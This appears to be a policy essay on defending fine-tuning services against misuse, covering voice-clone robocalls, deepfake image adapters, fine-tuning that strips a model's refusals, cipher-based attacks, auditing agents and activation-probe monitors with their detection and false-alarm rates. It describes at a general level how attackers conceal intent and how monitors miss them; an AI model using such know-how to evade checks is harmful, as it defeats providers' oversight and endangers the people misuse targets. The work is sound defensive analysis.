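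Kramer had paid Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, $150 to make the recording. Carpenter told NBC News that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost him $1. The security company Pindrop traced the voice to software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, which reportedly suspended the account used.

The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for using a false caller ID, and Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Neither penalty was for cloning the voice. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025. ElevenLabs introduced a list of "no-go voices" that its customers could not clone, starting with candidates in the American and British national elections.

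This case probably involved no training, although it is often grouped with image adapters. ElevenLabs offers a slower "professional" kind of cloning, which trains a model on at least half an hour of recordings, and an instant kind, which uses a short sample as a reference while the model generates speech and leaves the weights unchanged. Instant cloning is therefore closer to customization by instruction, with a recording in place of a written prompt. Carpenter's 20 minutes suggest he used the instant version. If he did, checking whose voice was in the sample could have stopped him, but checking training jobs would not have.

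Image abuse may also depend less on adapters in a few years, even if it keeps growing. The IWF reports that single applications can now do what used to take several tools and some technical knowledge. *Harm without limits* also has a section on nudification apps, which can work from an existing photograph. Even a mainstream chatbot can produce sexualized deepfakes without an adapter. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a survey of the technologies behind non-consensual intimate images, cites a report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over such images.

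### How these abusers differ from the malicious customer in the papers

In the language-model papers, malicious customers train a model to remove its refusals, whereas people who train image adapters usually do so to add a face. This difference helps explain why abuse of image customization is so much easier to find. A fraudster who wants a language model without refusals can download one that somebody else has altered, but no public model can reliably draw a particular classmate or colleague until somebody gives it pictures of her. When the victim isn't famous, training can therefore add a lot to what an abuser is able to do.

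People who misuse open image models usually don't have to overcome a refusal, because the models run on their own computers, where they can switch off any built-in filter. The harmful score used in laboratory papers is a poor measure of this abuse, because the abuser needs only one convincing picture.

The usual checks on a hosted service might not catch a model trained on someone's photographs without their consent. A data screen for harmful content would flag nothing in twenty holiday photographs of a woman, and the finished adapter could pass a test by producing similar pictures. The provider would need to know whether she had agreed to this use of her photographs, which the training file doesn't show.

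The people responsible are often ordinary users. Some of Civitai's uploaders were dedicated specialists, but about half had shared only one model of a real person, and the site's bounty customers needed no skill. The person harmed is identifiable, has no account with the provider, and may never find out which tool or website was involved.

The counts are most likely to miss private victims. People upload celebrity adapters because strangers want them, but a man who trains an adapter on pictures of his former girlfriend has little reason to publish it. If he did, a researcher searching for the tag "Celebrity" wouldn't find it. The 34,439 models on Civitai could therefore be a small part of the total, and we can learn very little about private victims from them.

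The same figures can also overstate the problem. Some of the models may never have produced a sexual image, and one person can download hundreds of models. Surveys of potential victims avoid some of these difficulties. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. But several students may have heard about the same picture, and few would know whether its maker had trained an adapter or used an app that needed only one photograph.

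## Weighing defences against each kind of adversary

A provider with a limited budget has to compare common faults that rarely hurt anyone much with rare attacks that might hurt a lot of people. Putting both into money is crude, but it makes the comparison possible. The value of a defence over a year is roughly

*V* = *N* · *s* · *H* · *u* · *b* − *C* − *F* · *L*,

where:

- *N* is the number of attempts in the year;
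- *s* is the chance that an attempt leads to harm if nothing stops it;
- *H* is the harm when it does, in dollars;
- *u* is the marginal uplift, written as the share of that harm the abuser couldn't have caused with the next best tool;
- *b* is the share of attempts that the defence blocks;
- *C* is the cost of running the defence;
- *F* is the number of honest customers it wrongly refuses, and *L* is the loss from each refusal.

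"Attempt" is an odd word for what an accidental customer does. For that customer, *N* counts the training jobs that weaken the safeguards.

Suppose a provider handles 100,000 training jobs a year and is considering two defences. The first retests every finished model and sends back those that have become less safe. It is aimed at customers who make a model less safe by accident. The second has an AI agent inspect every job for signs of a malicious customer who is hiding their intent. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) measured a 56% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate for the second defence in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*. All the other numbers are invented.

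| Input | Accidental customer | Concealing malicious customer |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (*N*) | 20,000 | 10 |
| Chance of harm (*s*) | 5% | 10% |
| Harm each time (*H*) | $2,000 | $50 million |
| Marginal uplift (*u*) | 50% | 5% |
| Share blocked (*b*) | 60% | 56% |
| Harm prevented | $600,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Running cost (*C*) | $200,000 | $500,000 |
| Wrongly refused (*F*), at $300 each | 500 | 1,000 |
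| Value (*V*) | $250,000 | $600,000 |

On these numbers, both defences are worth buying, and the one against the rare attacker is worth more. But that defence loses $520,000 a year if either the uplift for that attacker is 1% instead of 5% or there are two attempts a year instead of ten. If the harm is $500 million instead of $50 million, it gains $13.2 million a year.

The first column is sensitive too, since halving the number of weakened models would make retesting a slight loss. But the provider can count those models by testing its customers' models before and after training. It can't count concealing customers this way, because the ones who succeed look like other customers. The uplift changes whenever somebody releases a better free model. Laboratory attacks supply only part of *s*, the chance that the model answers.

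### Three views on where to spend

One view is that providers should spend on defences against the abuse they observe. Raff and colleagues, who looked for real attacks by outsiders with limited knowledge and found none, come close to this view. So do Apruzzese and colleagues, who criticize the assumption that attackers compute gradients. A provider that followed this advice would fund monitoring, defences against stolen keys, and consent checks for image models, because these address abuse with documented victims. It could later check whether the spending had reduced the number of cases.

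The number of observed cases depends on the defences already in place, so a low count doesn't show that a defence is unnecessary. For example, a data screen that rejects openly harmful files prevents the abuse that would show it was needed. Published abuse reports also have selection effects. If a harm is large enough, the first observed case would come too late to be useful.

The second view is that providers should prepare for rare catastrophic misuse before anyone observes it. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an adversary with far more money than the malicious customer with 20 cents. They assumed a skilled team with specialist data, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The team could retrain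 gpt-oss but couldn't build a model of the same quality from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it largely kept its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, by training it to use a web browser, and in hacking, by training it on 264 practice challenges.

The biology training worked fairly well, but the altered model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it led by one point. In outside tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

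The hacking training achieved little. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 tries at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many tries against a copy of some software, but doing so on a live system would be conspicuous.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" danger level in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

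Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. An adversary with much less money could probably have achieved much of that improvement, so the threat model's large budget may have added less than its size suggests. The comparison with other open models is also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models to be dangerous.

The reassuring result is already dated. OpenAI will shut down o3 on 11 December 2026, and Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 now writes working exploits for some known browser flaws. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

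A sceptic can reply that talk of catastrophe can be used to justify any expense. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion, and the expected number of attempts in a year, the chance of success and the marginal uplift are each 0.01, the expected harm is $5 million a year, enough to pay for a decent security team. If each is 0.00001, the expected harm is half a cent a year. Nobody can tell from past incidents which guess is closer. A study like OpenAI's helps by replacing the guess about uplift with something closer to a measurement, but it can't show how many people would try.

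The third view is that providers should judge a model by its marginal risk and put more effort into defences downstream, where the harm would occur. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain how to assess marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They start with a specific threat, establish how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences work against it, and count only the risk the models add. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue for downstream defences in *AI safety is not a model property*. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, so email filters and browsers are better placed to stop the fraud.

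Marginal risk fits the evidence on ordinary scams well, since a fraudster can choose from several adequate free models. But Wallace and colleagues, who used marginal risk themselves, warn against relying on it alone. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each was only slightly more capable than the last. If each release raised the risk by 3% over the best existing model, 24 releases would double it.

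Downstream defences also work only if someone downstream can act. Email companies can filter phishing, but no similar filter protects a woman whose former boyfriend trains an adapter on her photographs.

These views differ most on how much a provider should spend defending against malicious customers who conceal what they are doing. Under the first view, it would spend very little, and under the second, a good deal. Under the third, the spending would depend on how much more capable the models that customers can train are than the free ones. At present they are mostly only slightly more capable, or even less capable, but the gap would grow if providers let customers train their best models.

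### Which defences affect which adversaries

The table gives rough judgements of how much each defence affects each adversary. It assumes that an access thief uses or resells the stolen account without training anything.

| Defence | Open malicious | Concealing malicious | Accidental | Data poisoner | Self-hoster | Access thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data screening | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial | None | None |
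| Safety examples in training | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Retesting the finished model | Strong | Partial | Strong | Partial | None | None |
| Monitoring use | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Strong |
| Identity checks | Partial | Partial | None | None | None | Weak |
| Key security | None | None | None | None | None | Strong |
| Limits on who may train | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |
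| Rules for model hosts | None | None | None | Weak | Partial | None |

Data screening is cheap to run and works best against people who don't hide what they are doing. An ordinary filter won't flag the file of a customer who makes a model unsafe by accident, although a method like DataShield could find some of the risky examples in it. For images of real people, the provider would also have to ask for evidence of consent.

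Safety examples add a reward for refusing to the training objective. The provider includes some harmful requests paired with refusals, so that training minimizes

−Σ log *P*(customer's reply | prompt) − λ Σ log *P*(refusal | harmful request).

The number λ sets how much the refusals count. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored lost refusals, which suggests that λ needn't be large. If it is too large, the garden shop's chatbot may start refusing to discuss slug poison. This defence suits customers who weaken a model's refusals by accident, because it can repair the model without accusing them or rejecting the job.

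Retesting a model after customization catches weakened safeguards, whatever the cause. The provider should compare each model's results with those of the same model before customization. The tests should include requests from the customer's field, where Chhabra and colleagues found failures that a general test missed.

Monitoring use is the only defence in the table that strongly affects both open malicious customers and access thieves. It can also catch the many abusers who never train a model and just rephrase their requests. But it has to run for as long as the model does, and it depends on reading customers' traffic, which some customers pay to avoid.

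Identity checks make new accounts harder to get. Alibaba's thousands of false Claude accounts suggest that a light check adds little difficulty. A strict check would hinder an organized abuser more, but it would also turn away honest customers who lack the right documents.

Unlike most defences, securing API keys keeps out almost no legitimate customers. A provider can let customers set spending limits, make keys expire, and restrict keys to their own servers. The substitution argument is also weaker here. A thief might be able to get the same answers from a free model, but preventing the theft still spares the victim the bill.

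Almost no defences work against people who host models themselves. Rules for sites that host models can make altered models harder to find and protect specific people, as Civitai's ban on real people's likenesses partly did, but they don't remove copies people already have. Most of the useful effort against self-hosters is therefore either before the weights are released or downstream of the model.

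A provider that uses only one of these defences is likely to miss some attacks. Li and colleagues tested defences applied before, during and after training against attacks made at each of those stages. A defence designed for one stage seldom worked against an attack from another, and how well it worked also depended on the model.

### How well detection works

Egler and colleagues tested their auditing agent on 13 models they had trained through OpenAI's service. Eight came from known attacks and five from harmless jobs, including everyday instructions, a protein dataset and text in Kashmiri. Basic content moderation of the training files didn't detect the attacks, so the attacks represent customers who hide their intent, not those who are open about it.

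The agent was Claude Sonnet 4. Besides reading the training file and questioning both versions of the model, it could get a summary of the whole file, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, adapt that test to anything suspicious in the file, and run code. It scored each job's risk from 0 to 10. The researchers repeated the audit 20 times for each model, for a total of 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones.

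The table shows the share of malicious audits that it flagged. The last row is for a second agent that reviewed ten separate audits before giving a score.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| File, both models and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
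| File and both models, with ten audits reviewed | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a detection rate of 56.2%, but that setting allowed one false alarm in 100 audits. With all tools and no false alarms, the agent detected only 6.2% of malicious jobs. If the 100 audits were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%, and it is even less certain because the audits cover only five harmless jobs. The version with a second reviewer looks more useful to me, since it caught almost half of the malicious jobs without flagging an honest customer.

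Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. For example, the agent detected when training on Alpaca had weakened a model's refusals. The Kashmiri model also occasionally complied with harmful requests, though its answers were neither very helpful nor coherent. An agent built to catch malicious customers can therefore also find customers who weakened a model's refusals by accident. The provider should repair these customers' models and close only the accounts of malicious customers.

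Because attacks are rare, nearly all of the agent's alarms would be false, which neither rate shows on its own. In the example above, 10 of the 100,000 jobs were malicious. The agent would catch five or six of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 180 would be correct. Rejecting all the flagged jobs automatically would be unfair and expensive. If one person spent an hour reviewing each, the work would take about 25 weeks, which a large provider could manage.

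A *probe monitor* works later, when someone sends the finished model a request. It is a small classifier that reads the model's activations and estimates whether the request is harmful. If *h* is the list of activations at the last token of the request, a simple probe calculates

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *c*)),

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *c*. The provider can block requests for which *p* is above a chosen threshold and send the borderline ones for another check.

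Youstra and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, tested this on Llama 3.1 70B. They fine-tuned some copies of the model on ordinary datasets, one dataset per copy, and others to accept harmful requests written in cipher. They then trained a single probe on activations from many of these copies and tested it on requests it hadn't seen, including some in three ciphers that were new to it.

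The table compares the probe with three other monitors. The first two columns cover all seven codes. The last column shows each monitor's worst result on the ordinary models, which received both normal and openly harmful requests.

| Monitor | Average detection of coded requests | Lowest for any code | Lowest accuracy on ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99.4% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| The customized model, asked to check the request | 96.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
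| A separate Claude model | 89.5% | 45.8% | 83.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Under 0.1% | 0% | 65.9% |

The probe detected more than 99% of the requests in two of the new codes and 96.8% in the third. A probe trained only on plain text did much worse with codes, so the provider has to anticipate that attackers will use codes, but apparently not every code they might use. The probe also adds little compute, because the model calculates the activations anyway.

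The probe scored nearly twice as high as the auditing agent, but the results aren't directly comparable. The probe judges single requests and was tested against one family of attacks on one open-weight model, while the agent judges whole training jobs and was tested against a wider range of attacks. A provider could use both, since the probe might catch what the agent missed.

On a service with a million requests a day, even a 0.4% error rate could also mean up to 4,000 wrongly blocked requests a day, if most requests are innocent and all the errors are false alarms. Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe on attackers who adapt to it. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect that a more sophisticated adversary might succeed.

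### Closing or restricting a service

A provider can avoid having to detect misuse by not letting customers train models at all. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service in stages. Although it didn't give abuse as a reason, the closure will partly act as a defence by blocking jobs from malicious customers along with those from honest ones.

Suppose that closing the service would cost 5,000 organizations $2,000 a year each in rewritten software or worse results, for a total of $10 million. In the worked example, the accidental and concealing customers together added $3.5 million of harm, so closure would cost about three times as much as the harm it could prevent. The real balance may differ, but the calculation shows how much uplift a trained model would have to provide before closure made sense as a defence.

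The customers who have invested the most in custom models are hit hardest. OpenAI gave only three months' notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the models trained on them would stop working, although its usual minimum for generally available models is six months. It recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers will have to use instructions to reproduce the old behaviour because by then they won't be able to train it through the self-serve service.

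In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money and computing spent on a trained model would be wasted. Another complained that OpenAI's products now left no room for experimenting with machine learning. A poster in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money and said the change hurt the main appeal of its services.

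Some of these customers will train open-weight models instead. That is fine for the garden shop, but a malicious customer who does so avoids all the provider's checks, and the provider loses the chance to learn from the attempt.

Restricting access can be better than closing the service if the restriction is based on risk. OpenAI's staged closure sorted customers by whether they had recently used a trained model. That is a reasonable way to wind down a product, but it would be a poor security measure, since an active fraudster would have kept access while a new hospital customer lost it. OpenAI takes a more relevant approach in the life sciences, where organizations can apply for a less restricted version of its services. A provider could do the same for training by offering its older models to anyone and its best ones only to vetted customers.

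### OpenAI's approval rule for resellers

OpenAI has also restricted who may pass on access to its models. Its *Usage policies* (2026) require anyone who runs a "model-access intermediary platform", or another service that gives third parties direct access to the models, to get the company's review and approval first. An application that only uses a model to power its own features doesn't need approval for that reason alone. OpenAI added the rule on 21 October, and its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that the rule took effect on 20 November.

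The rule covers model routers, which pass a request to one of several models, and AI gateways, which manage a customer's access to models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026), approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate and deal with suspected misuse, and coordinate enforcement. In *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), Huxiu interprets the last duty to mean that a user banned from one service must not be able to continue on another.

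This addresses a gap, because a provider that sees only a reseller's account can't easily tell one customer from the next. Anthropic found that a dating-fraud studio had bought its access through resellers. Huxiu reports that some Chinese resellers sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price by drawing on pools of cheap accounts. Honest buyers would also benefit from fewer such sellers, since Huxiu cites an audit in which resellers' versions of models scored up to 47% lower than the official ones, and about 46% of fingerprint tests failed to confirm that the model was the advertised one.

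The rule will probably do less to stop theft. A group like Storm-2139, which was already breaking the law and the provider's terms, won't apply for approval. The operator of a criminal chatbot might also present it as an application with its own features, which needs no approval, although OpenAI's other rules would still prohibit it. The rule should mainly affect businesses that want to stay on good terms with OpenAI but haven't looked closely at their customers.

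Some of those businesses will lose customers or have to change a lot. Huxiu's main example is b.ai, which was founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun and has more than two million users. They can log in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously, and Huxiu argues that b.ai will have to change this or give up OpenAI's models. Huxiu also suggests that OpenAI wants to protect its revenue from cheap resellers, and that approval could help large, compliant companies such as OpenRouter keep out smaller competitors. Approval could still improve security, but these motives are a reason to want its criteria published.

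Anthropic has meanwhile tightened its regional restrictions on Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes an update, in force since 12 November, that clarifies which people and businesses the restrictions cover. A regional rule is simpler to state than an approval process, but it excludes honest users in those regions and doesn't affect abusers elsewhere.

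### What providers could publish

Providers already hold much of the information needed to fill in the formula. OpenAI has published a count of hundreds of thousands of trained models, but it dates from April 2024 and leaves out failed jobs. OpenAI also counts the abusive networks it has disrupted, but that is a different measure. The following figures, published every quarter, would be much more useful.

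| Published figure | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Training jobs submitted | The base for every other rate |
| Share blocked by the data screen and by the test of the finished model | How much work each defence does |
| Share of blocked jobs confirmed malicious | Attempts by open malicious customers |
| Share of accepted jobs found malicious on closer inspection | Attempts by concealing malicious customers |
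| Safety scores before and after training | How often accidental customers weaken a model, and by how much |
| Successful appeals | Honest customers wrongly refused |

The provider could investigate a sample of jobs instead of every one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers submit 20,000 jobs in a quarter and the checks block 1,000. Reviewers look at a random 200 of the blocked jobs and judge six to be malicious. From this, the provider would estimate that about 30 of the 1,000 are malicious, with a plausible range of 11 to 64.

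The reviewers then inspect a random 500 of the 19,000 accepted jobs and find no malicious ones. By the rule of three, at most about 0.6% of the accepted jobs, or 114, are malicious. If the reviewers would recognize only 56% of concealed attacks, the limit rises to about 200. Even this wide range would be much better than having no estimate, and it would show whether the invented figure of ten concealing customers a year was at all plausible.

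An average safety score could hide a few badly weakened models among thousands of unchanged ones, so providers should publish the spread, such as the share of models whose rate of harmful answers rose by more than five percentage points. They should also use the same test each time and name the base model.

Quarterly totals would reveal very little about how the checks work, although details of what triggers a rejection could help attackers. Providers might still object that publishing the totals would help attackers, but embarrassment is probably a bigger obstacle. A high number of malicious jobs looks bad, and if the number is low, customers may ask why the provider rejected so many honest files.

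OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). That would be a convenient place to report on more than three years of records from its self-serve training service, which will have stopped accepting jobs that January. Google and Microsoft still take new training customers and could start counting cases of misuse now.
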